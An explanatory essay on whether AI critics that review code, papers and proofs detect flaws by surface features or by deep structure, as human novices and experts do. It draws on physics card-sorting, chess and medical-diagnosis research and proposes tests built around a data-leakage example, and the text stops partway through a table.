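# Do AI Critics Find Flaws as Novices or as Experts Do?

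## What the question means and how it can be tested

An AI critic is a language model asked to detect, locate or explain flaws in a piece of work, such as a proof, a program, a scientific paper or a diagnosis. *Critique Ability of Large Language Models* (2023) defined this skill as the ability to identify flaws in a model's responses to queries, but the work can also come from a person. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024) describes a typical setup, in which the critic receives a question and an answer and writes a plain-text critique with comments attached to quotations from the answer.

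The comparison with novices and experts comes from research on human expertise, which found that novices tend to go by a problem's literal features and experts by its underlying principles. The most famous example is a study of how people sort physics problems. It is an open question whether an AI critic resembles a novice, an expert, or neither.

Critics of this kind are already routine in software. Programmers submit changes to a shared program as "pull requests", and a reviewer reads each one before it is added. According to GitHub's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting*, the company's AI assistant now does more than one in five code reviews on its platform. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) reports that an automated reviewer reads every pull request inside OpenAI, and that by October 2025 it also handled more than 100,000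 external ones a day. In scientific publishing, the AAAI-26 conference attached one clearly labelled AI review to each of 22,977 papers (*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*, 2026).

Developers also use critics to grade a model's answers during training and to check what other AI systems produce. Trębacz and colleagues treat grading and deployed review as different jobs. A grader used in training can be over-sensitive, because a missed error does more harm there than a false alarm, while a deployed reviewer should raise fewer false alarms even if it misses more errors. Their reviewer commented on 36% of the pull requests written entirely by OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. A code change followed 46% of those comments, compared with 53% of the comments on human-written pull requests.

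### Terms and measures

A surface feature is something a reader can notice in a work without understanding it, such as the wording, the layout, the objects it names or a missing standard section. Deep structure is the principle or dependency that determines whether the work is right, such as a physical law, the flow of data through a program or a step of inference. A generic criticism is an objection one could make about most works of the same type. In machine learning, the usual example is "more baselines are needed", where a baseline is a simpler method that a new one has to beat.

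Suppose a paper contains 10 real flaws, and a critic makes 8 reports, of which 6 describe real flaws and 2 are false alarms. The critic's recall, the share of the real flaws that it reports, is 6 out of 10, or 60%. Its precision, the share of its reports that describe real flaws, is 6 out of 8, or 75%.

Neither figure means much alone, since a critic can raise its recall by reporting everything that looks faintly suspicious. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, and the best system caught 71. He did not measure false alarms, so the system may have raised a handful of them or hundreds. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* has the opposite gap. It reports that engineers marked less than 1% of the reviewer's findings as incorrect, which bears on precision but does not show how many bugs the reviewer missed. In *Auditing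 AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) addressed both precision and recall by giving each system clean copies of real papers and copies with planted errors.

Precision matters more when false alarms do more damage. Trębacz and colleagues value a finding as the chance that it is right times what it saves, minus the effort of checking it, minus the chance that it is wrong times the damage of a false alarm. Suppose, for illustration, that a correct finding saves 60 minutes, every finding takes 10 minutes to check, and a false alarm does damage equal to another 20 minutes. At 75% precision, the average finding saves 45 − 10 − 5 = 30 minutes. At 25% precision, it loses 10 minutes, so the user would be better off without the critic.

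### A worked example

A research team wants to predict which patients will be readmitted to hospital within 30 days of discharge. It has records on 400 patients, with 2,000 variables for each. The team uses all 400 patients to pick the 20 variables most strongly associated with readmission. Then it sets aside 100 patients at random as a test set, fits a model to the other 300, and gets an AUC of 0.85 on the test set. AUC is the probability that the model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who was readmitted than to one who was not, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

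That figure is suspiciously good. In *Predictive Modeling of the Hospital Readmission Risk from Patients’ Claims Data*, a study of 27,138 patients with chronic lung disease, two standard hospital risk scores reached about 0.60, and the best model built on medical knowledge reached 0.643. The invented team's figure is inflated because the team used the test patients' outcomes to help choose the variables, so those patients can't stand in for new ones. Among 2,000 variables, some will track readmission by luck. In 400 patients, the correlation between readmission and an irrelevant variable varies around zero with a standard deviation of roughly 1/√400, or 0.05. Even if all 2,000 variables were noise, the best 20 would each show a correlation of about 0.13 or more, positive or negative. These chance correlations carry over to the test patients, because they were in the pool when the team chose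 the variables, but not to new patients.

Statisticians call this data leakage. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, list eight types, including selecting variables on training and test data together, and their survey found that leakage affected 294 papers across 17 fields. Hornaday, Werbicki and colleagues (2025) describe a real case close to the readmission study in *Machine learning for the prediction of spontaneous preterm birth*. They were trying to validate an earlier prediction model based on gene activity in mothers' blood, and they picked out promising genes using all of their data before splitting it. Their neural network scored 0.85 on the test set, but only 0.54 after they removed the leak. A peer reviewer of an earlier, unsuccessful submission had pointed out the mistake, and they came to suspect the same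 mistake in the study they were checking.

A critic that goes by the surface of the readmission paper would report that the sample is small and that there are too few baselines to compare the model with. One that goes by the structure would report that the test patients' outcomes influenced the choice of variables, so the score does not measure performance on new patients. It would recommend that the team split the data first and choose the variables within the training set.

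The complaint about sample size is valid, which makes the difference between novice and expert criticism hard to score. In *Data leakage inflates prediction performance in connectome-based machine learning models*, Rosenblatt, Tejavibulya and colleagues (2024) deliberately introduced this same leak into models that predict traits from brain scans. In one dataset, it raised the correlation between predicted and actual attention problems from a useless 0.01 to 0.48. The effect was smallest in their largest dataset, so a small sample makes the leak worse but is a separate problem. Kapoor and Narayanan classify small datasets under data quality, separately from leakage. The guide *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) lists very high accuracy on a small sample with many variables as a symptom of this leak. An expert may well notice the sample size first, but would then ask where the accuracy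 came from. A team that answered only the surface complaint, by recruiting more patients and adding baselines, would still have the leak.

One paper cannot settle which kind of critic is at work. Three versions of its methods passage can do better.

| Version | Methods passage | Critic going by structure | Critic with stock complaints | Critic matching familiar phrasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed | "We kept the 20 variables most strongly associated with readmission in all 400 patients, fitted the model on a random 300 and tested it on the other 100." | Flags the leak | Small sample, few baselines | Flags the leak |
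| Flawed but reworded | "We fitted the model on a random 300 of our 400 patients and held back the other 100 for testing. Its inputs were the 20 variables that best separated readmitted patients from the rest in a screen of the whole cohort." | Flags the leak | Small sample, few baselines | Misses the leak |
| Repaired | "We kept the 20 variables most strongly associated with readmission in a random 300 of the 400 patients, fitted the model on the same 300 and tested it on the other 100." | Reports no leak | Small sample, few baselines | Raises a false alarm |

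A critic should flag the leak in the flawed and reworded versions but not in the repaired one. A critic going by structure may still mention the small sample, which all three versions share. The reworded version describes the split first, although the selection still used everyone's data. The repaired version keeps the order and most of the wording of the flawed one.

Only the repaired version can show whether a critic raises data leakage out of habit. "Check for data leakage" is now such a common remark in machine learning that a critic could attach it to every paper, and it would be right about both flawed versions. The passages leave out the test score because an honest repair would lower it from 0.85 to perhaps 0.6, and a critic could then tell the versions apart by that number alone.

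### Signs of each pattern

Asking a critic to group problems is the closest parallel to the research on people. Suppose the problems are the readmission study, a sound study of readmission, and a study of house prices that picks its variables before splitting the data. A critic that groups by surface would put the two hospital studies together, while one that groups by structure would put the readmission study with the house price study, because both have leaks. Kapoor and Narayanan found it hard to search for past reports of such errors because each field has its own terms for them. Grouping is weak evidence by itself, because a critic may sort correctly when told to look for principles and still overlook the leak in an ordinary review.

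Comparing the critic's verdicts on the three versions is more informative, because it shows whether they follow the flaw or the wording. The test needs both a version with the flaw repaired and a version with the text reworded. If a tester only repairs the flaw, a critic that has memorised one tell-tale phrase can pass, provided the repair removes that phrase. If a tester only rewords the text, a critic can pass by flagging everything. A critic that understands the flaw may still do somewhat worse on the reworded version, since awkward phrasing slows human experts down too. The size of the drop therefore matters, as does how the critic compares with people who read the same texts.

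A third sign is repetition across works. A tester can apply a critic's complaints about one paper to another paper of the same type and count how many still fit. "The sample is small" would fit a great many papers, while "the screen in the second paragraph used the test patients' outcomes" would fit almost none. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) measured agreement between critics of the same paper, and found 21% overlap between pairs of AI reviewers and 3% between pairs of humans. Agreement is a different quantity from repetition, since two critics can agree because both recite the same stock objection or because both found the same real flaw. A high rate of repetition doesn't prove the complaints wrong either, since many papers do have small samples.

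The final test is how a critic ranks its complaints. The leak undoes the readmission study's main result and a missing baseline does not, so a critic going by structure should put the leak first. Sharma (2026), in *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal*, provides a finer test by comparing matched analyses with and without a leak, on the same data and splits. Choosing variables on all the data before the split added 1.93 percentage points of AUC on average. Rescaling variables on all the data before the split, which looks nearly the same on the page, changed the average by about a hundredth of a point. Both break the rule that test data must stay out of the preparation, so a critic is right to mention the rescaling. But a critic that ranks the two equally is probably reacting to the phrase "before the split", since only the choice of variables uses the test patients' outcomes.

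### Being right, and how a critic gets there

How often a critic is right is separate from how it reaches its verdicts, and a good result on one can hide a poor result on the other. For example, a test set might contain 100 readmission studies, 50 with the leak and 50 sound. If 40 of the leaky studies and 10 of the sound ones have small samples, a critic that flags every small study as flawed, without reading the methods, makes 50 reports, 40 of them correct. Its precision and recall are both 80%. Yet the same critic cannot tell the repaired study from the flawed ones among the three versions above, because all three have 400 patients. A critic can also reason soundly and still reach the wrong verdict, for example by tracing the data correctly through nine pages and missing a clause on the tenth.

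Much of the evidence on AI reviewers concerns only outcomes. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, found AI reviews better than reviews by well-paid human experts on every measure they could construct. This is strong evidence about the quality of the reviews, but it doesn't show whether the AI found flaws as novices do or as experts do. Agreement between an AI's accept-or-reject verdict and a human's is even weaker evidence on that question. As Kim and colleagues point out, two reviews can reach the same recommendation while naming entirely different problems, and human verdicts are unstable. When the NeurIPS conference sent a sample of submissions to two committees, in 2014 and again in 2021, one committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

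How a critic finds flaws matters when it reviews work unlike the work it was tested on. The critic that condemns small studies does well only if the studies with leaks are also the small ones. It misses a leak in a large study, and an author who learned how it judges studies could pass its review without fixing anything.

A third possibility is that AI critics fit neither human pattern. In people, the signs of expertise tend to appear together, because the same years of practice teach a physicist both to recognise the principle behind a problem and to know which errors are serious. They may not appear together in a language model. Yang, Thelwall and He (2026), in *Beyond Human-Likeness*, compared human reviews of some 11,500 machine-learning papers with reviews by Gemma3-27B, a fairly small open model. Of the weaknesses that humans raised, 45% concerned a paper's concepts, significance or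 limitations, against 38% of the model's. Yet the model argued its points more fully, scoring 1.75 on a five-point scale of argument depth where humans scored 1.58. When the model was prompted to review as an expert would, its share of these higher-order weaknesses rose only to 41% while its argument depth rose to 2.96, so the prompt mostly widened a difference that already existed.

Those numbers correspond only loosely to the distinction between surface and structure. The coding scheme counts a complaint about how a team selected its variables as procedural, not higher-order, even though it is the decisive objection in the readmission study. The study does show that expert-sounding argument and expert choice of target do not always occur together. Kim and colleagues found something similar with stronger models. About a quarter of the issues their AI reviewers raised appeared in no human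 review, and the 45 scientists who rated the reviews described 16 recurring weaknesses that the human reviewers did not share, including a poor grasp of a subfield's conventions and a tendency to lose track of long submissions. A critic might well group flaws by principle, let wording sway its verdicts, and check every equation in an appendix that no human reviewer would open, so testing for one of these signs cannot replace testing for the others.

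## What experiments on human experts found

The claim that novices go by a problem's surface features and experts by its underlying structure rests largely on four small studies of physics problems. Chi, Feltovich and Glaser (1981), in *Categorization and Representation of Physics Problems by Experts and Novices*, examined how people classify a problem before solving it. Research on chess, medicine, mathematics and programming has since complicated the claim, mainly by showing that experts in all four fields rely on quick recognition as well as on principles.

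### Sorting physics problems

In the first study, the experts were eight advanced doctoral students in physics, and the novices were eight undergraduates who had just finished a semester of mechanics. Each person received 24 textbook problems on separate cards, three from each of eight chapters, and grouped them by how similar their solutions would be. They had no pencil or paper, so they couldn't work out the answers first. They then sorted the cards again and explained their groups.

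The experts and novices differed mainly in which problems they grouped together. Seven of the eight novices paired a problem about a block on a ramp with another ramp problem, and one explained that both "deal with blocks on an incline plane". Six of the eight experts paired the same problem with one about a spring, because the conservation of energy solves both. Experts also took longer, at 45 seconds a problem against 30 for novices. The number of groups was similar, averaging 8.4 for experts and 8.6 for novices, and both experts and novices closely reproduced their first sorting on the second attempt.

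Chi and colleagues counted the objects in a problem, the physics terms in its text, and the physical arrangement it describes as surface features. They defined deep structure as the law that solves the problem. By that standard, the novices did more than match words, since they recognised a merry-go-round and a rotating disk as the same kind of object. The experts also paid some attention to objects. Two of the eight had a group for springs, and "angular motion" was among the four largest categories for both experts and novices.

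Textbook problems that share a physical law may be alike in other ways, so the second study used 20 problems in which surface features and underlying principle varied independently. In two problems, a man lowers himself to the ground on a rope that runs over a pulley to a lighter block. The texts are identical except for the final question. One asks for the tension in the rope, which requires analyzing forces, and the other asks how fast the man is moving when he lands, which is easiest to find from energy. People should group these two problems together if they sort by surface features and separate them if they sort by principle.

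The design was stronger than the evidence it produced, which consists of sortings by just four people:

- A novice with one mechanics course grouped almost entirely by objects. One of his labels was "Always a block of some mass hanging down". He also filed two problems under conservation of energy because their stories mention energy, although the main principle in both is conservation of momentum.
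- A fourth-year physics student used principles but subdivided them by object, with separate groups for force problems involving pulleys, springs and ramps.
- A graduate student sorted by the three laws in the design, but put four problems under a law that the designers had not intended.
- A physics professor departed from the design on only one problem. He had already spent considerable time thinking about how to solve all 20 for another task, so his was not a sorting at first sight.

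The answer key was also open to dispute. An engineering student had assigned each problem to a law, choosing the simpler or more elegant solution when both forces and energy would work. In *Assessing Expertise in Introductory Physics Using Categorization Task* (2011), Mason and Singh report discussing this criterion with physics professors, many of whom felt that any correct method should count as expert. Mason and Singh decided not to repeat the study.

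The last two studies had only two experts and two novices each, but they show more about how experts work. In one, people had three minutes to say everything they knew about a type of problem. Asked about ramps, a novice listed the angle, the mass and height of the block, and the friction, and mentioned conservation of energy only at the end. An expert began with Newton's laws and conservation of energy, and said when each applies. She then described the same features as the novice.

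In the other experiment, people thought aloud about how they would approach each of the 20 problems. The novices pointed to things named in the text, such as friction, gravity or a pulley, while the experts pointed to conditions they had to infer, such as "no external force" or a clear "before and after". One problem was to find the maximum compression of a spring when a block falls onto it. A novice set the force of gravity on the block equal to the force of the spring. An expert set the block's energy at the top equal to the energy stored in the spring at the bottom.

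The choice greatly affects the answer. If a one-kilogram block falls one metre onto a spring with a stiffness of 1,000 newtons per metre, the novice's equation, mg = kd, gives a compression d of about 1 centimetre. That is where the block would eventually come to rest. The expert's equation, mg(h + d) = ½kd², gives the furthest point it reaches, about 15 centimetres. The novice's error is the unstated assumption that the forces balance at the lowest point. Each term in the novice's equation is a correct formula for a force, so a reader who checked only the formulas would miss the error.

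Experts used a problem's wording to find the principle. In a related experiment, eight experts and eight novices circled the words that helped them judge how hard a problem was, and the experts' words were almost always a subset of the novices'. One of the physicists named a candidate principle after reading, on average, a fifth of the problem, then used the rest to confirm or reject it. If other experts work the same way, the time spent checking would help explain why they sorted more slowly.

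### How well the result has held up

Other researchers have had trouble reproducing the sorting result. Most of the original cards are lost, and *The Boiling-Frog Problem of Physics Education* (2025) describes the method as "notoriously difficult to replicate". *An empirical approach to interpreting card-sorting data* (Wolf, Dougherty and Kortemeyer, 2012) reports that most attempts to repeat it fail, according to an informal survey of physics education researchers, and that the failures go unpublished. It also describes an earlier attempt by Veldhuis, who had 94 introductory students, 20 professors and others sort several sets of problems. He could draw no conclusion from a set that imitated the original or from a similar set of textbook problems. The expected difference between novices and experts appeared only in two sets he had built by crossing surface features with physics principles,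 and even there the novices' sorting was more complex than grouping by surface features.

Wolf and colleagues then ran their own experiment, in which 18 physics professors and 23 novices sorted 50 problems. They argued that the original analysis had relied too much on the names and sizes of groups. Two people might each have a group of five called "conservation of energy" and yet agree on only two of the problems in it. So they measured the distance between two sorters, r and s, from the pairs of problems that each had put together:

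d = ½ Σᵢ Σⱼ |Xʳᵢⱼ − Xˢᵢⱼ|

Here Xʳᵢⱼ is the number of groups in which sorter r placed both problem i and problem j. Suppose one person sorts four problems into {1, 2} and {3, 4}, and another sorts them into {1, 3} and {2, 4}. Both made two groups of two, so counting groups would not distinguish their sortings. The distance between the sortings is 4, because turning one into the other breaks two pairs and creates two new ones.

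Wolf and colleagues analysed these distances to find the main ways the sorters differed. Two dimensions explained about 87% of the variation. The larger one separated "stackers", who made a few broad groups and often placed a problem in several of them, from "spreaders", who made many narrow groups. This difference had nothing to do with physics. Only the second dimension separated experts from novices. Wolf and colleagues suggest that card sorting may reflect how people organise their offices more than whether they are experts.

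The choice of problems also affects the result. In his dissertation, *Expert and Novice Categorization of Introductory Physics Problems* (2012), Wolf tested many small subsets of the 50 problems and found that a few problems could distinguish experts from novices if they were easy, came from a wide range of chapters, and required different methods. He called such sets "rigged". The difference between experts and novices can still be real, but a tester can make it look large or disappear by choosing the problems, so a single score on a single set is weak evidence.

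Easy problems may work best because experts agree about them. Wolf and colleagues describe a study by Lin and Singh in which professors sorted quantum mechanics problems. The professors who graded the results sometimes preferred another person's grouping to their own, and no ideal sorting emerged.

Mason and Singh raised a different objection, about who should count as an expert. They gave 25 mechanics problems to 403 introductory students, 21 graduate students and 7 professors, and counted a category as good if it rested on the underlying physics. On average, students in the calculus-based course placed 34.4% of the problems in good categories, and students in the algebra-based courses placed 18.7%. The calculus students' results overlapped heavily with the graduate students', while the professors did much better than both. The "experts" in the 1981 study were graduate students, so it may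 have compared two groups with fairly little expertise.

The novices also looked less naive than those in the original study, none of whom had used Newton's second law or energy principles as a category. In one of Mason and Singh's algebra-based classes, 18% of students used the second law when sorting the seven surviving problems from that study, and 31% used energy. Mason and Singh suggest that the original volunteers may have forgotten some physics since taking the course. Wolf and colleagues suggest that teaching may have changed in response to the 1981 result.

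Students who chose a poor category did not always understand the problem poorly, either. In interviews, some students who filed a problem under "friction" knew that Newton's second law would solve it. One of them said "force" was too vague because so many problems involve forces. Professors did not share this worry. The category a person chooses when sorting problems is therefore an imperfect guide to how that person would solve them.

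Professors made a different kind of mistake. They sometimes named the wrong principle for a problem, but corrected themselves when Mason and Singh asked them to reconsider or to outline a solution. Mason and Singh attribute this to "compiled" knowledge, meaning ready-made conclusions about a familiar class of problem. As an example, they cite an older study in which many physics professors at Berkeley said that a pendulum has no acceleration at the lowest point of its swing. That conclusion holds for a block at the midpoint of its slide back and forth on a spring, and the professors applied it to the pendulum because both belong to the same class of motion. But a pendulum moves along an arc, so it is accelerating towards its pivot at the lowest point.

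### When surface and structure compete

Surface similarity can mislead experts too. In *The relation between problem categorization and problem solving among experts and novices*, Hardiman, Dufresne and Mestre (1989) asked experts and novices to judge which problems they would solve in similar ways. Experts relied mostly on deep structure, but surface similarity made their judgments worse. Novices relied mostly on surface features, although they could use deep structure under some conditions. Novices who used principles more also scored higher at solving problems.

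Mestre, Dufresne and colleagues (1988), in *Hierarchical Problem Solving as a Means of Promoting Expertise*, explain how the test works. A person reads a model problem and two others, and chooses the one with the more similar solution. Only one of the two shares the model's principle, and that is the correct choice. The two strategies predict different scores:

| The two problems on offer | Score if choosing by surface | Score if choosing by principle |
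|---|---|---|
| One shares only the surface, the other only the principle | 0% | 100% |
| One shares only the surface, the other shares both | 50% | 100% |
| One shares nothing, the other only the principle | 50% | 100% |
| One shares nothing, the other shares both | 100% | 100% |

The test has five items of each type, so a person who goes purely by surface features would average 50%. Random guessing would give the same average, so distinguishing the two requires the scores for each type. Mestre and colleagues gave the test to 42 students who had earned at least a B in their physics course. The students averaged 60%, much closer to the score expected from the surface strategy than to the score expected from the expert one.

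Some of these students then practised with a program that made them choose a principle before doing anything else. Their score on the similarity test rose from 56% to 66%, while two comparison groups did not improve. All three groups got better at solving problems, but the students trained on principles gained no more than the others. They used the program properly on fewer than half of the practice problems, so this was not a fair trial of the method, but it shows that people can learn to classify by principle without becoming better at applying it.

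Novices show a similar weakness in transfer experiments. The review *Seeing Deep Structure From the Interactions of Surface Features* reports that students who have solved one problem typically fail on a second that has the same deep structure but looks different on the surface. Experts depend less on surface resemblance, but Hardiman and colleagues' result suggests that it can still influence them.

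### Recognition in chess

Chess provided the first strong evidence that expertise depends on recognition. In *Thought and Choice in Chess*, first published in Dutch in 1946, the psychologist Adriaan de Groot asked players to think aloud while choosing a move. Grandmasters chose better moves than weaker but capable players and usually had good candidates in mind from the start, though they did not look much further ahead. They could also reconstruct a position almost perfectly after seeing it for a few seconds.

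Chase and Simon (1973), in *Perception in Chess*, tested whether strong chess players simply have better memories. They showed a master, a strong amateur and a beginner positions with about 25 pieces for five seconds each. With positions from real games, the master replaced about 16 pieces correctly, the amateur 8 and the beginner 4. With randomly arranged pieces, the master's advantage disappeared. Chase and Simon concluded that strong players see a board as a few familiar clusters of pieces, which random positions do not contain.

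Gobet and Simon later qualified this result in *Recall of Rapidly Presented Random Chess Positions Is a Function of Skill* (1996). They pooled a number of experiments and found that stronger players have a small advantage on random boards. They reasoned that someone who knows a very large number of patterns will find a few even in a random arrangement. Most of the master's advantage still depends on the pieces being arranged as they normally are in chess, so a sharp drop in performance on strange material is not a sign of being a novice.

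Recognizing a familiar solution can also keep people from seeing that a case is different and has a better answer. Psychologists call this the Einstellung effect. In two papers from 2008, *Inflexibility of Experts* and *Why Good Thoughts Block Better Ones*, Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet studied it in strong chess players. They asked players for the shortest win in a position that could be won with either a famous five-move pattern that every good player knows or an unfamiliar three-move sequence. Many found only the famous one. On a nearly identical board where the famous pattern did not work, players of the same strength found the short win far more easily.

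When the familiar solution was available, players performed like others about three standard deviations weaker. The effect shrank as skill rose, and the best players were the least affected. Eye-tracking suggested how the effect works. After finding the familiar win, players reported looking for a better one, but their eyes kept returning to the squares that mattered for the solution they already had.

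The effect also appears outside chess. *Expertise as mental set* (1998) used puzzles in which people look for a single word connected with three others. In some conditions, knowledge of a subject made people worse at these puzzles because it led them to search the wrong part of the range of possible answers.

### Medical diagnosis

Doctors also begin with a guess. In *Medical Problem Solving* (1978), Elstein, Shulman and Sprafka observed doctors as they examined actors playing patients. The doctors formed a handful of hypotheses within the first few minutes, then asked questions and ordered tests to choose between them. Those whom colleagues regarded as outstanding worked in much the same way as the others. Success on one case was a poor predictor of success on the next, a finding that researchers call case specificity. This suggests that diagnostic skill depends less on a general method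 than on knowledge of particular diseases.

On one account, that store consists of illness scripts, each a clinician's organised memory of a disease. A script links the people who tend to get the disease, the malfunction that causes it, and the signs it produces. Feltovich, who had worked on the physics studies, developed the idea with the physician Howard Barrows in 1984. For an infection of the heart valves, the script might link a patient who injects drugs, bacteria that enter the blood through a needle and settle on a valve, and a fever with a new heart murmur. A doctor with this script can recognise the disease from a few details and then check whether the rest fit.

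*On Acquiring Expertise in Medicine* (Schmidt and Boshuizen, 1993) explains how scripts develop. Students first learn long causal chains from biology. With practice on patients, they condense each chain into a short clinical concept, which the paper calls encapsulated knowledge. An experienced doctor may say only "sepsis" where a student describes how bacteria spread, how blood vessels widen and why the pressure drops. The doctor still knows the biology and can reason through it in a difficult case.

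As a result, the people who explain a case at greatest length are often advanced students, not experts. The students may also remember more of its details. The length or thoroughness of an explanation is therefore a poor measure of expertise. This matters for comparisons such as the one by Yang and colleagues, where a fairly small language model argued its criticisms more fully than human reviewers did.

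### Checking proofs and finding bugs

Finding a flaw in someone else's solution differs from solving the problem yourself, because the critic reads finished work whose author may have made every step look plausible. Fewer studies have examined finding flaws than solving problems, but experiments have tested mathematicians and programmers, who look for flaws constantly.

Selden and Selden (2003), in *Validations of Proofs Considered as Texts*, gave eight mathematics undergraduates four attempted proofs of one theorem: if n² is a multiple of 3, then n is a multiple of 3. Only one attempt was valid. Another proved the converse, that if n is a multiple of 3 then so is n². Its algebra was correct, so checking it line by line would not reveal the flaw. The students' first verdicts were right about half the time, no better than guessing. They tended to check the calculations and neglect the overall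 logic. By the end of the interviews they were right about four times in five without having been taught anything in between, so many of their early mistakes came from not rechecking the proofs rather than from inability.

In *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs*, Inglis and Alcock (2012) recorded the eye movements of undergraduates and research mathematicians as they judged short proofs. Undergraduates spent a larger share of their time on the formulas. Mathematicians moved back and forth between consecutive lines more often, which suggests they were working out the unstated reason one line follows from another. This is the closest human parallel to the distinction between an AI critic that judges by surface and one that judges by structure, because the participants were looking for flaws rather than sorting problems.

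The mathematicians did not always agree about whether short, elementary proofs were valid. In *On Mathematicians' Different Standards When Evaluating Elementary Proofs* (2013), Inglis, Mejía-Ramos and colleagues asked 109 research mathematicians whether an argument from undergraduate calculus was a proof. They disagreed, and applied mathematicians accepted it more often than pure mathematicians did. Most of those who accepted it still did so after reading an objection that other mathematicians had raised. The disagreement was partly about how much a proof may leave out, which more careful reading would not settle.

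Programming has clearer answers, since a program with a bug gives the wrong output. Vessey (1985), in *Expertise in Debugging Computer Programs*, recorded 16 professional programmers thinking aloud as they searched for an error. The more expert ones built a picture of the whole program and how its parts worked together, and moved through it smoothly, while the less expert ones had more trouble thinking of it as a system.

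*Debugging by Skilled and Novice Programmers* (Gugerty and Olson, 1986) found that skilled programmers debugged faster and more accurately than novices, largely because their early ideas about the bug were better, even though they had studied the code for less time. Novices often added new bugs while looking for the original one. Gugerty and Olson attributed the difference mainly to how well each group understood the program, at least for the simple programs in the study.

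Expert programmers needed less study than novices to form a good hypothesis, while expert mathematicians put more work than novices into figuring out how the lines of a proof connect. A programmer can test a guess immediately by running the program, but a reader of a proof has to test it mentally. Critics of scientific papers are usually in the mathematician's position, since they can rarely rerun the study.

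### What carries over to judging a critic

Experts match patterns too, so pattern-matching alone does not mark a critic as a novice. Physicists name a principle after reading a fifth of a problem, and doctors form hypotheses within minutes. An experienced statistician might suspect data leakage in the readmission study from section one as soon as she read that the team had screened its variables on "all 400 patients". Her expertise would show in the next step, when she checks whether the 400 included the test patients. If the team had used only the training patients for screening, she would drop the suspicion. Her response to the repaired version of the study can therefore distinguish her from a critic that reacts to the phrase without checking, but the speed or confidence of her response cannot.

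Experts can also be somewhat sensitive to wording. Hardiman's experts did worse when surface features were misleading, and Chase and Simon's chess master lost most of his advantage on unnatural boards. A tester who compares a critic with experts on reworded texts should choose practising specialists, because graduate students may resemble good undergraduates more than they resemble professors.

The Einstellung experiments suggest testing whether a familiar complaint stops a critic from finding a more serious one, just as the famous five-move win hid the shorter one. Simple detection scores don't measure this. The readmission study has a small sample, which any reviewer would notice, as well as a leak. A tester could write a second version with 40,000 patients and the same leak. If a critic reports the leak in the large study but only the sample size in the small one, it can find the leak,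 but the familiar objection stopped it from doing so in the small study. The leak would also inflate the score much less in the larger study, so the tester should leave the scores out of both versions.

Case specificity is a reason to test critics on many kinds of flaw. A physician who diagnoses one disease well may do poorly on another, and a critic that spots leakage very well may be weak on faulty randomisation or a misapplied theorem. Wolf's results also show that the choice of items can create or conceal a difference, so a tester should decide in advance which surfaces and flaws to combine, and report the results for each combination. Planted flaws have an advantage because the tester knows where they are. When mathematicians cannot agree whether a short calculus argument is a proof, a critic that disagrees with one of them has not necessarily made a mistake.

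## AI models given the tests made for human experts

Researchers have given language models several of the tests that separate human novices from experts. A physicist repeated the card-sorting task with one model. Medical researchers have used script concordance tests, which measure how a doctor revises a diagnosis, and paired cases meant to provoke the Einstellung effect. These tests show whether a model recognises the principle behind a problem and whether it changes its answer when a decisive detail changes. A critic that relies on structure has to do both, but none of the tests involves finding a flaw in someone's work.

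### Sorting exam questions

In 2025, Gerd Kortemeyer, a physicist at ETH Zurich who had worked with Wolf on card sorting, gave the task to GPT-5 Thinking, a version of OpenAI's GPT-5 that works through a problem at length before answering. He uploaded a single batch of 60 multiple-choice questions from the final exams of two introductory courses and repeated Chi's instruction to sort by similarity of solution. The model sorted them into 18 groups, including "Momentum & collisions", "Fluids & buoyancy" and "Circuits". Kortemeyer judged the outcome "not novice-like" in *The Boiling-Frog Problem of Physics Education*.

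That much is fair, since the model made no group for ramps, cars or graphs. But its groups are close to the chapters of an introductory textbook, and a question's vocabulary is usually enough to identify its chapter. A question about a lens belongs to optics, and one about a capacitor probably belongs to circuits. Over a full year of physics, sorting questions by the objects they name produces many of the same groups as sorting them by topic. Chi's experts did something harder when they grouped a problem about a block on a ramp with one about a spring.

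GPT-5 Thinking put only mechanics problems in its energy group and placed problems about the energy stored in capacitors under circuits. This is correct under Kortemeyer's coding rules, in which a single "energy conservation" group covering both mechanics and electricity is too abstract. Chi's problems all came from mechanics, so her study does not show whether experts would combine the two.

He also reported only one sort by the model and no sorts of the same questions by people. Wolf's results suggest that a single sort is weak evidence of expertise. The exam questions were probably new to the model, but Chi's study is famous, and a model trained on descriptions of it may have learned what an expert's sort should look like.

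Kortemeyer's elevator problem is more informative about how the model works. A woman stands on a scale in an elevator, with a known tension in the cable. The task is to find the scale's reading on Earth, its reading on the Moon with the same tension, and its reading on Earth for a toddler with a fifth of her mass. Students who plug in numbers straight away recalculate everything for the Moon, although gravity cancels out, or they divide the woman's reading of 645 newtons by five and get 129 for the toddler. The correct reading is 137, because the elevator accelerates faster with a lighter passenger. GPT-5 Thinking worked in symbols, showed that gravity cancels, and got all three readings right. Asking it to act like an undergraduate changed its tone but had little effect on its method. However, this is only one problem, and Kortemeyer had published it years earlier.

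A decisive sorting test would use new problems in which surface features and principles vary independently, like the two rope-and-pulley problems in Chi's second study. Hardiman and Mestre's three-problem test would suit a model well, especially the items where one option shares only surface features with the problem to be matched and the other shares only its principle. A model that guessed would get 15 or more of 20 such items right only about 2% of the time. The tester should repeat each item with the options reversed, and give the same items to professors and students. Even a perfect score would not show whether the model uses the principle when it reviews a solution that looks finished, such as the novice's equation for the block falling on a spring.

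### Revising a diagnosis

Medical schools use script concordance tests to assess judgment when the facts are ambiguous. Each item describes a patient and a possible diagnosis, then adds one new fact. The test-taker rates how the fact changes the likelihood of the diagnosis, from −2 (much less likely) to +2 (much more likely). A panel of experienced doctors rates the items first, and their answers are used for scoring because no single answer is correct. An answer's score is usually the number of panellists who chose it divided by the number who chose the most popular answer.

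Suppose a 60-year-old man has chest pain and is short of breath, and his doctor suspects a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. The new fact is a heart rate of 110. A fast pulse fits a clot, but it also fits pain, fever and anxiety. An invented panel of 15 doctors might produce these scores:

| Answer | Panellists who chose it | Credit |
|---|---|---|
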